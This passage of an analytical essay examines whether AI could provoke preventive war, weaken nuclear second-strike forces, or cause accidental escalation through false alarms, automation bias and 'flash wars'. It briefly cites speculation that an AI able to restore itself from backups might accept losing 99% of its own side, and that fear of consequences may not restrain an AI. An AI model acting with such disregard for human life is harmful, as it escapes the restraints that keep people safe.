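which is more than the 1.2 from war as long as q is below 60%. A leader who merely suspects that AI will transform the balance of power should therefore wait. The danger is that waiting may use up the time in which an attack could still succeed, so the pressure to act could rise suddenly if clear evidence of a breakthrough appeared.

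### Allison's sixteen cases

The best-known historical evidence comes from the political scientist Graham Allison, who counted sixteen cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one (*Destined for War*, 2017). Twelve ended in war. Allison calls this danger the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens's growing power and the fear it caused in Sparta.

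The historical cases don't show that the United States and China have a 75% chance of war. Joseph Nye objects that it isn't clear what counts as a case. Britain allowed Prussia to build a powerful German empire in the nineteenth century and then fought Germany in 1914, which could be one case or two. We would also need to know how often great powers fought when neither was overtaking the other. Great-power wars were so common in earlier centuries that many of these rivals might have fought anyway.

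Allison's count also mixes preventive wars with other kinds. In 1941, Japan, which Allison lists as the rising power, attacked the United States. Allison lists the First World War as a conflict between a ruling Britain and a rising Germany, but Fearon describes German leaders who feared that Russia was growing too strong, which makes Germany the declining power relative to Russia.

Only two of the sixteen cases began after 1945, the Cold War and Germany's growing influence in Europe after 1990, and neither led to war. If each had carried a 75% chance of war, the chance of both ending peacefully would have been only about 6%. This is weak evidence that power transitions have become safer, especially since nobody expected Germany to fight Britain and France in the 1990s.

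We can learn more about preventive motives from individual wars than from the total number of wars. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Levy, by contrast, found that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves.

The crisis of July 1914 fits Levy's view better. Russia might have wanted to promise not to use its growing strength to threaten Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced such a promise. German leaders were therefore willing to risk a war with Russia sooner rather than later. Their fear of Russia's growth made them reckless but not determined to fight, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

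The United States faced a similar choice after the Second World War. It was the only state with nuclear weapons until 1949 and expected the Soviet Union to build them eventually, but it didn't attack. States have been more willing to strike weaker rivals that didn't yet have nuclear weapons, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. There is good historical evidence that fear of decline makes leaders accept more risk, but not that it usually leads to war.

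### Keeping the peace by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to stop any state from dominating through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance, its rivals would disable its AI project. They might begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. In a passage quoted in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the three expect that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities".

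In the two-period bargain, this is a threat that keeps the later odds from falling very far. If both states believed the threat, neither would gain by racing for dominance or need to start a war to stop the other from achieving it. Sabotage might also give a frightened state an alternative to war. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war, although Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

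Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as an analogue of mutually assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. But under MAIM a state has to attack first, because of what it thinks its rival's AI is about to become, rather than respond to an attack that has already happened.

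That makes detection a serious problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in twenty large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and that a state's spies identify 90% of these bids but also raise a false alarm about 10% of ordinary projects. Only about a third of their alarms would be real. A state that acted on every alarm would usually sabotage an ordinary project, and its victim would have good reason to see this as aggression.

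Red lines are also hard to draw. States would have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, such as a certain amount of computing power or an AI that can improve itself without human help. The defence analyst Karl Mueller warns in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that an explicit red line allows a rival to come right up to it safely. A vague one might discourage the rival from approaching it, but also makes misunderstandings more likely. Leaders dislike binding themselves in advance, and American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out threats to enforce red lines over the past decade.

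The worst problem is escalation. American AI development is spread over many sites and companies, so an attack small enough to stay secret probably wouldn't do enough damage, and one big enough to stop it would be obvious. The United States might then threaten to destroy the attacker's AI projects, but Mueller and his colleagues point out that a state losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own projects to destroy its rival's more valuable ones. To deter such a state, the United States would have to threaten something worse, and a fight over data centres could become a much larger war.

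MAIM also requires each state to leave its AI projects open to sabotage, although each has an obvious reason to protect its own. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang may well be right about what states would want to do if they were frightened. Their argument that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace is weaker, because neither side can easily tell when the other's AI work has gone far enough to provoke it.

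### Could the leader promise restraint?

The leading state could try to reassure its rivals instead of relying on threats. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might show that it would not engage in "trampling", their term for using powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They argue that reassuring rivals would be in America's own interest, since even a war it won against China would be extremely damaging.

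They see two main obstacles. A penalty that seems large today might seem trivial to a state that could dominate the world. American intentions could also change, either because new leaders took office or the same leaders became more ambitious once they had the power. China would have to trust the present American government and every later one that controlled the AI.

A state that is growing stronger can't remove its rival's reason to attack by spending money to show good intentions. A state that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would be just as willing to spend the money, because it would gain even more from avoiding an attack while it grew stronger. This applies to money spent now and to payments that continue for years, as long as the state makes them whether or not it keeps its word.

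Public promises are a little better, since breaking them would damage the country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant United States might no longer care what other countries thought. Patell and Guest think penalties that depend directly on US actions are more likely to work. For example, the United States could place valuable assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise. But it would be hard to find assets worth more than the chance to dominate the world.

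The strongest promise would make trampling impossible. Developers could try to build AI that refused to help with it or lacked the dangerous abilities. However, nobody knows how to make AI refuse reliably, and rivals would need proof that there was no secret system without the restriction. Ordinary scientific work by AI could still lead to new weapons. Every later generation of AI would also need the restriction, and a rule that nobody could remove would be dangerous if it turned out to be bad.

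In the near term, Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. Diplomats could talk regularly with their counterparts to find out whether the other side is becoming alarmed. Companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Companies' actions may matter even if the government doesn't control them, because Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power.

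These measures would not fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. But a real rival would probably be less certain, and it wouldn't need complete reassurance. Suppose the declining state in the first row of the table is certain that its odds will collapse, but the rising state has promised it half of the prize in the second period. Peace is then as good as war for the declining state if it thinks there is a 40% chance that the rising state will keep its promise. If the declining state is only 80% sure that its odds will collapse, a 25% chance is enough.

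The best argument for trying restraint is that even rather doubtful promises might be enough. A state considering an attack would need much more trust if a broken promise could mean losing its independence and not only the prize. Restraint would also work better if the leading state gave away some of its strength. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to do this, and that European powers sometimes let their rivals make matching gains to remove the motive for a preventive war. Today the leading state might share AI technology, though this would also help the other state build weapons.

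### Would faster progress make things clearer?

Sarah Kreps argues for a fast, open race because she thinks uncertainty is dangerous. Her essay in the collection she wrote with colleagues points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers knew little about each other's intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She doesn't expect rivals to publish their code, but she says they could reveal enough through test results and the amounts of computing power and energy they use. Governments and companies could also build separate systems for simulating crises but agree on common rules for testing them.

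Kreps makes a good case that better information should help with one of Fearon's explanations for war, that both sides are overconfident because they can't measure each other's strength. But preventive war can happen even when both sides know exactly how strong they are. In the two-period bargain, the declining state attacks because it knows its rival will be stronger later.

Better information could make a preventive war more likely. A state that sees a 50% chance that its odds of winning will collapse should wait, but it should attack if it learns that the collapse is certain. Faster progress could also make the shift in power larger before anyone has time to negotiate. But a very fast shift might leave the weaker state too little time to organise an attack. Openness would be safest if it showed that the two sides were nearly level, or if it came with promises that the weaker side had some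 reason to trust.

Kreps also assumed in 2025 that fully general AI was 15 to 30 years away. Rendall and colleagues note that many experts now expect it within a decade. If those experts are right, the period of uncertainty that worries her may be shorter than she expected, but states will have less time to agree on what to reveal.

### Would leaders really attack?

A preventive war over AI requires leaders who believe that AI could decide the balance of power, and many may not. Rendall and colleagues think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers are torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers.

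This protection may not last. Donald Trump has already said that whoever wins AI wins. Such claims could persuade Chinese leaders that the United States expects to dominate them, though they don't show that he would go to war over AI. Mueller therefore advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AI will do for its armed forces. But AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate, because doing so attracts investment.

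*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise on how the United States might respond to a crisis over advanced AI. Participants who thought the first country to build general AI would gain a lasting advantage urged a more aggressive response. The exercise can't show how likely a war is, because participants didn't have to live with the results of a real one. But it supports Mueller's view that what leaders believe about AI could matter more than what AI can actually do.

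Mueller suggests that instead of attacking, Chinese leaders might let the United States take the lead, steal or copy its discoveries, and try to use them more effectively. Sabotaging American research would then be counterproductive. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the American government could control an AI built by a private company. The country in the lead might also have a motive to attack, to stop others from catching up.

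Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that AI will cause an open preventive war. The United States and China both have them, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looks harmless. But they add that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that a state might take a similar risk if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

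A small covert attack is more likely than an open war. A cyberattack on a data centre or sabotage of its power supply would cost little and might never be traced to the attacker. Mueller thinks states are easiest to deter from a major war, because the harm it would do is so obvious, and harder to deter from actions like these. The attacker might see the operation as a cautious alternative to war, but the victim would have to guess whether a larger attack would follow.

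## Could AI make nuclear arsenals vulnerable to a first strike?

Nuclear weapons discourage an open war over AI only while each side expects the other to be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability. If a state could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, it would have much less to fear from a war. The rival would know this too, and might fire its weapons early rather than lose them.

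The United States has missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, as well as bombers. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks, while Britain relies entirely on submarines. An article in Lawfare calls nuclear deterrence the most important element of the AI race, more important than AI itself. A country that came second in AI would still be very hard to dominate if it could destroy its rival's cities.

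### How few warheads are enough?

One modern warhead can kill about 400,000 people in a crowded city, so ten warheads that each hit a large city could kill four million, more people than the United States has lost in all its wars. Hardly any political gain would justify that loss, so an attacker who wanted to be safe would have to destroy nearly all of the other side's nuclear weapons before they could be launched.

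The table shows how hard this is against a state with 200 targets, if each attack succeeds or fails independently. Each silo, truck and submarine counts as one target.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

Destroying 99% of a rival's launchers would be extremely difficult, and the attacker would still usually face retaliation. A single surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours in 2026.

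In practice the attacks would not be independent, because one mistake, such as failing to recognise a type of decoy, could leave dozens of targets intact. For the same average success rate, this correlation makes both complete success and disastrous failure more likely than the table shows. The attacker couldn't find out in advance which to expect.

Specialists disagree about how useful a first strike would be if it destroyed nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's weapons would achieve little, since the other 10% could still devastate the United States. American policy has long aimed to limit damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Few presidents would choose to lose two cities, but one who thought nuclear war was coming anyway might see a first strike as the way to lose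 two instead of twenty. Even a partial ability to disarm a rival could therefore be dangerous in a crisis.

### What experts expected in 2017

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes three workshops that RAND held in 2017, where AI researchers and nuclear specialists considered what AI might do by 2040. Some thought that even advanced AI would be unable to find every hidden weapon, because it would have little data and face many decoys. Others feared that AI would upset the nuclear balance, or expected states to trick each other's systems.

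In one exercise, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could let a state track its rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed because an opponent can control what a machine-learning system detects by making small changes to images or other inputs.

AI has improved enormously since then, but several of the obstacles Geist and Lohn described have little to do with how clever the AI is.

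### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, and the sea bends and scatters sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. The US Navy has nevertheless worried for decades that Moscow would find a way to target its missile submarines, according to *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021).

AI would have to track every submarine at once by continuously combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) suggests that large numbers of radar and laser satellites could catch glimpses of submarines, which underwater drones would then follow. But the radar detects a submarine's wake only in certain conditions, and the lasers need clear weather. The United States does not plan to launch the first satellite of its own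 radar network until 2028. The drones would need to be quiet, last for months and communicate through water. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) points out that this requires better batteries and electronics as well as better AI.

In the most useful recent assessment, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Eli Sanchez examined AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. Sanchez found that only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, offers a real improvement in detection, and that the gain is incremental. None of these technologies is a meaningful near-term threat to submarine fleets that are hard to find today.

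Geography makes some fleets safer than others. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. American submarines can sail straight into the open ocean. Russia and China now tend to keep their submarines near home, where they can guard them. Stefanick notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) that the sensors and drones that might threaten submarines can also protect them.

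A navy can also use decoys that play recordings of a submarine. These cost far less than searching an ocean. In an extreme case, the great powers could move missile submarines into large lakes such as Superior or Baikal, as James Fearon mentions in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A fleet can become easier to track for a decade or two, as the Soviet fleet did, but even then the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once.

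### Tracking missile trucks

Missile trucks are easier to see than submarines, and AI is better suited to finding them. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives foreign governments pictures for training image-recognition software. In the late 1980s, American researchers used the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet missile trucks.

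However, a truck can drive away while the weapon is in flight. Geist and Lohn report that, in RAND's model, even an attacker who knew exactly where a truck was at the moment of launch would need several large warheads to be confident of destroying it. Weapons that steer better in flight would help the attacker, as would firing from close by. But a state would notice, and be alarmed, if its rival moved such weapons close to its borders. Because these moves would be noticed, the two sides could agree to keep the weapons away and check that the agreement held.

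A state can cheaply make its missile trucks harder to find by covering roads with netting, driving the trucks faster or building decoys. If it builds four convincing decoys for each real truck, an attacker who can't tell them apart needs five times as many weapons. Radar satellites work through cloud and darkness, so a dense network would remove some of the old hiding places. But the attacker would still need to track every launcher at once, pass the positions to its weapons and hit them all before they moved. Horowitz thinks an attacker would probably hesitate because so much could go wrong, but accepts that there is too little evidence for a firm judgement.

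Small arsenals are more exposed. The United States would like to find the launchers of minor nuclear powers such as North Korea, and Russia and China worry that the same technology could eventually threaten their own launchers.

### Shooting down the survivors

A missile defence that couldn't stop a full attack might still stop the warheads left after a first strike. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each of the 200 targets in the table, and a 90% chance of shooting down each warhead that the survivors launch. If each survivor launches one warhead, the missile defence raises the chance that none gets through from practically zero to 13%. A first strike with a 99% chance of destroying each target would achieve the same without any missile defence. But if one of the survivors is a submarine with 200 warheads, about 20 of its warheads will get through.

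The defender has less than 30 minutes to detect the missiles, predict their paths and hit them while they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. AI could speed up the predictions and help tell warheads from decoys. But it needs good data on the rival's decoys to learn the difference, and the rival can hide them or stage misleading tests.

Missile defence is also discouragingly expensive. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The American Golden Dome project includes interceptors in space, which might hit missiles earlier in their flight, but a rival can respond with more missiles and decoys, or with weapons that avoid the defence altogether. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, and Fearon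 thinks it chose to do so partly because it worried about American missile defence.

### Breaking into command systems

An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate. Leaders learn of an attack and respond to it through a network of satellites, radars, bunkers and radio links. The American network has more than 150 systems according to 80,000 Hours, and more than 250 according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point.

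This is the most uncertain of the four routes, because AI is already good at finding flaws in software. Pimpale cites Mythos, an Anthropic model that proved very good at this in 2026, but thinks an attacker is unlikely to fully take over a rival's warning system and expects AI to be more useful for causing confusion or delay. A delay of a few hours could still matter a great deal if the attacker used it to hunt for missile trucks and submarines.

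States can keep their most important systems off outside networks, use different software in different places and prepare for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that a nuclear attack had destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass launch authority down if its leaders were dead.

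An attacker can't test its malware on the real nuclear command network, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a war. The attacker would have to test it on a model of systems whose details are secret. Nobody has publicly shown that AI can disable a nuclear command system, but this is weak reassurance because a government that had found a way would keep it secret.

### Fearon's argument

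In a 2025 essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that countermeasures would frustrate even a superintelligent attacker. If AI can hack command systems, he says, states can isolate them more thoroughly from other networks. If AI perfects missile defence, they can deliver bombs by sea or smuggle them in. Fearon has no answer to an AI that can brainwash the officers in charge, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among our five biggest problems.

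He also thinks intelligence has limits that more intelligence can't remove. If a general chooses between several plans by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the result beforehand. A first strike would also involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse together. Suppose there were 1,000 essential steps and each had a 99.9% chance of working. The chance that all of them worked would be

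0.999^1000 = 37%.

AI could run better simulations, but its estimate of the 99.9% would depend on assumptions that nobody could check. Edward Geist goes further and argues that combining the data from all the sensors may be too hard for any computer. Fearon doesn't need this stronger claim, because he only has to show that an attacker could never be confident enough. He makes a good case for this when a state has hidden its weapons well.

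### Could an AI leader outspend the defender?

The best reply is Pimpale's argument that a disarming strike has always been unaffordable rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. But if AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the rival has no comparable AI, each missile the rival builds costs ten times as much as stopping it. A country with a large lead in AI could then build satellites, drones and interceptors faster than a weaker one could respond.

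The example requires a hundredfold fall in the price of interceptors, but Pimpale's forecast for the mid-2030s is a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware, which would only make the two prices equal. Even a tenfold fall looks optimistic. Pimpale uses the accounts of two space-launch companies, which spend 49% to 69% of their money on research and administration. If AI cut this spending by nine tenths and left production costs unchanged, total costs would fall by 44% to 62%, and the $10 million interceptor would still cost about $4 million to $6 million.

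Pimpale expects the price of components to fall as well, because most of it covers design and testing. An instrument that a satellite uses to find its bearings can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. This argument is reasonable for specialised equipment made in small numbers, but tens of thousands of interceptors would need a lot of metal, fuel and factory work, and the defender's decoys and netting are cheap even without AI.

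Pimpale also thinks AI could weaken moral restraint. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with smaller warheads and little fallout, which might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands. The lower death toll would make an attack easier to contemplate, but it would not help the attacker destroy all of the enemy's nuclear weapons.

The argument that AI could improve weapons too quickly for a rival to adapt is harder to answer. *Superintelligence vs the Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, expresses doubt that a first strike would succeed by itself, but argues that nuclear weapons only give a state without good AI of its own more time. The essay gives the hypothetical example of the United States getting modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. In reality, each improvement came slowly enough for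 the other side to adapt.

If AI compressed decades of research into a few years, the weaker side might not adapt in time. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* reports that leading technologists warned in July that they could be close to automating AI research, so it would be a mistake to dismiss this possibility. Rivals would at least notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors. Winter-Levy worries more about a sudden improvement in how one state analyses the intelligence it already collects, because nobody else would see it.

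Fearon has the better argument for the United States, Russia and China as long as none of them falls far behind in AI. The reply is more convincing for a country with few weapons and little AI, or if the attacker cared less about retaliation. A commenter on the LessWrong essay points out that an AI able to restore itself from backups might accept the loss of 99% of its own side. The count of cities above would then no longer measure how much retaliation is enough to deter an attack.

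### What frightened states do

A state doesn't know how well its rival's AI works, so it has to act on what it believes. Geist and Lohn argued in 2018 that a tracking system can be destabilising just by seeming capable, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does. They expected the riskiest time to come just after AI creates a new capability, when neither side understands its limits.

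The most obvious response is to build more weapons. A state can also adopt launch on warning, firing when its sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed, or let local commanders launch without further orders if its leaders die. Both policies make retaliation more certain, but they also make an accidental war more likely if the sensors are wrong. Smaller changes also carry risks. For example, missile trucks that drive faster will crash more often.

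Russia has already made some of these choices. Around 2000 it planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and rely on missiles carried by trucks. It later developed a new large silo-based missile, Sarmat, a change Geist and Lohn attribute to fears about American threats to the trucks. Silos are easy to find and would probably not survive an attack without their own defences, so Russia has more reason to launch Sarmat before an attack arrives, which leaves its leaders less time to think.

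North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangered its command system. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that projects such as Golden Dome could persuade other states that they need automation too. Horowitz expects that the more confident states are that they can retaliate, the fewer dangerous risks they will take with AI in their nuclear forces. If so, an American programme that frightened China could make the United States less safe even if it worked poorly.

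Uncertainty can also discourage a first strike. If both sides use AI to create fake images, signals and submarines, neither can trust its picture of the other's forces, so an attacker has more reason to hesitate. This is somewhat reassuring in peacetime, but in a crisis, a leader who feared losing everything might strike without waiting to find out whether the rival was equally confused.

### China's build-up and the end of New START

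China has about 600 warheads, according to *Superintelligence vs the Second Strike*, and the number is growing. The Irregular Warfare Center says the United States will have to plan for a three-way nuclear relationship for the first time. China is also adding AI to its armed forces, but this doesn't show that fear of American AI caused its nuclear expansion.

The timing suggests that AI was at most a secondary cause of China's silo building. Researchers found large fields of new silos in satellite photographs in 2021, before the AI boom that followed ChatGPT. China also had other reasons to build them, such as American missile defences, accurate conventional weapons and a possible war over Taiwan. Still, Geist and Lohn reported in 2018 that both China and Russia seemed to believe the United States was trying to use AI against their nuclear forces. AI may therefore have added to a fear that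 China already had.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until February 2026. The treaty ended for reasons unrelated to AI. Its terms allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine. Both countries have thousands of undeployed warheads and could load some of them onto existing missiles long before they could build new submarines. If they do, China's growing arsenal and the loss of the limits will be enough to explain the increase, even if AI played no part.

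The kind of weapons the great powers add would tell us more than the number about whether they fear AI-guided tracking. Extra warheads on a missile in a silo don't make it harder to destroy, and they make it a more attractive target. A state that feared such tracking should spend its money on decoys, quieter submarines, more dispersed launchers and better-isolated command systems. Most of these take years to build and some are secret, so ten months after the limits ended, it is too early to tell whether AI is changing what the great powers build.

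## Could AI in warning and command systems start a war nobody wanted?

A state that plans to launch its missiles on warning depends on the warning being right, and warnings are often wrong. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week. People had to assess each alarm before ruling it out. AI could help them, but it could also make them careless or leave them less time to think. It could even start fights between conventional forces that leaders then struggle to stop.

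### A lost pilot and five missiles

On 27 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane flown by Charles Maultsby strayed into Soviet airspace after collecting air samples near the North Pole. Soviet fighters couldn't climb high enough to reach it. The American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the alert over Cuba, and little except their pilots' discipline prevented them from firing one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy the next day that the Soviets could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

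Luck helped, but both sides also had time. Maultsby was over Soviet territory for about an hour, long enough for them to see that no attack was following him.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were very bad, since Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. By reporting a false alarm, Petrov removed one of the main steps towards a nuclear war, but we can't be sure that he prevented one, because he couldn't have launched anything himself and his superiors might also have rejected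 the alarm.

Petrov considered how likely an attack was apart from the satellite data. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and a warning system gives a false alarm one day in a thousand. Even if the system never missed an attack, only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. But the chance of an attack rises in a crisis, and nobody knows by how much. An AI can't learn how much from past cases, because there has never been a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state.

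### From sensors to launch orders

The danger depends on what a state uses AI for. It could interpret satellite and radar data, advise commanders, control conventional weapons, or decide whether to launch nuclear missiles.

The last of these gets the most attention but is the least likely. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to let AI make the most important decision of their lives. In China, only the head of the Communist Party, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 requests by the Chinese armed forces for AI-related work found none about nuclear decisions. Nuclear targets are also mostly large and chosen in advance, so AI would help less than in a fast conventional battle.

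This argument is good for leaders who expect to survive long enough to decide, but weaker for those who fear that the first strike will kill them. That fear is behind the Soviet Perimeter system and North Korea's threat of automatic retaliation, neither of which needs advanced AI. The Chinese requests are also only the published ones, and a state is unlikely to advertise for help with a secret launch system.

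AI already helps with the other jobs. In the 2026 war with Iran, AI helped American forces sort through possible targets, and they struck more than 10,000 in four weeks. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the American military used Anthropic's Claude during its January raid to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The strategist Kenneth Payne told Axios, "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but said AI already advises human strategists and shapes their discussions. A human can therefore make every nuclear decision and still depend heavily on AI.

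### Trusting the machine

People tend to accept an automated system's output even when they have reason to doubt it, a habit known as automation bias. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew controlled the decision to fire, but they had about a minute to make it and almost no information except what the system provided. They fired, killing both men in the jet.

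According to AI Frontiers, leaders would probably not follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. They might well reject a recommendation to attack, but they would find it much harder to reject a map that shows incoming missiles, especially if nobody in the room knows how the software produced it.

A more reliable system could make this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old warning system gives 100 false alarms a year and its operators miss one in a thousand. An error gets through about once in ten years. A new system gives only ten false alarms a year, but its operators trust it more and miss one in twenty, so an error gets through about once in two years. Petrov was suspicious partly because he knew his equipment was bad. Operators who have watched a system get everything right for years will find it harder to doubt, so they need regular practice with alarms that turn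 out to be false.

Leaders may also have less time to check a warning and choose a response. AI Frontiers estimates that they have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes, and that hypersonic gliders could cut this to less than ten. Gliders can fly low and steer around sensors, though they are not much faster than ordinary long-range missiles. The estimate is probably too pessimistic for the United States and Russia, whose satellites can detect the hot exhaust of the rocket that launches a glider. Both countries would know early that something was coming, but not where it would land.

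Even a few lost minutes could matter, because people under pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. Kennedy's advisers suggested many of their most dangerous options at the start of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, but he had almost a week to discard them before he announced a naval blockade.

### Flash wars

Automated forces on both sides could also react to each other faster than anyone can follow. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, calls this a "flash war", after the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010. American share prices fell by about 9% that day, mostly within minutes, as trading programs responded to one another's sales. Prices recovered most of the loss almost as quickly.

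In a flash war, one side's drones might misread a manoeuvre as an attack and fire. The other side's drones would fire back, its software would jam the radars that had guided the first shots, and the first side would take the jamming as preparation for a larger attack. Brundage thinks hotlines and diplomats would be too slow to interrupt this, and he sees no public evidence that governments have prepared for it. He adds that fear of the consequences might not restrain an AI the way it restrains people.

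An automatic five-second pause in trading of one important futures contract helped stop the stock market crash, but nobody can pause both sides of a war. Each state could program its own forces to stop and wait for orders after a first exchange of fire, but it would risk losing those forces if its rival didn't do the same.

Physical limits make a flash war less sudden than a flash crash. Ships and aircraft take time to move, and drones run out of ammunition. A flash war would probably destroy whatever was already within range and then slow down, except in cyberspace, where it could spread much further. No nuclear weapons would go off unless people ordered it. But leaders might learn within the same hour that a clash had begun and that they had lost a ship with thousands of sailors on board. They would then have to decide whether their rival had attacked deliberately.

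So a flash war is more plausible as the start of a crisis than as a whole war. It would be most dangerous if it damaged satellites or radars that a state also uses to detect nuclear attacks, because that state might think a first strike was coming.

### Could AI prevent mistakes?

In 1983, an AI that compared the satellite images with the sun's position and radar data might have recognised the reflected sunlight at once. AI can also check far more sensors than a human crew. If two sensors each give a false alarm one day in a hundred, and their errors are independent, both will do so on the same day only once in 10,000 days. The second sensor adds little protection if one faulty AI interprets the data from both.

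Faster analysis can also give leaders more time to think. If AI does in one minute what used to take ten, they gain nine minutes. But a state that fears losing its missiles will be tempted to respond sooner instead of using the extra time.

Sarah Kreps is fairly optimistic that AI will reduce misunderstandings between rivals, but she warns that language models still sometimes make things up. Such errors can accumulate when each step of an analysis relies on the one before. Kreps recommends that armed forces test their systems early and agree on what to do when a system fails, much as they keep maintenance records for aircraft.

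AI will probably reduce the number of false alarms. It is much less certain to reduce the number that people act on, because that depends on how much they trust the AI and how much time they have.

### How a smaller war could draw in great powers

Great powers may be more likely to clash in someone else's war than over a false alarm. Kempkey and her co-authors break this route into four terms. In a slightly simplified notation, the expected number of great-power wars a year is

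N × I × E × (1 − D).

N is the number of smaller wars, and I is the share in which great powers get involved on opposite sides. E is the chance that their involvement leads to serious escalation, and D is the chance that they then de-escalate. The authors don't give values for all the terms, but there were 61 wars and smaller armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. The table sets N at 60 and uses invented values for the other terms.

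| Case | I | E | 1 − D | Great-power wars per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.006 |
| Involvement and escalation each rise by a fifth | 12% | 6% | 2% | 0.009 |
| De-escalation fails twice as often | 10% | 5% | 4% | 0.012 |
| Involvement and escalation rise, but de-escalation improves | 12% | 6% | 1% | 0.004 |

The last term matters most because it starts so low. If leaders defuse 96% of these crises instead of 98%, they still look very successful, but the risk of war in each crisis doubles. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one great-power war rises from 17% to 30%.

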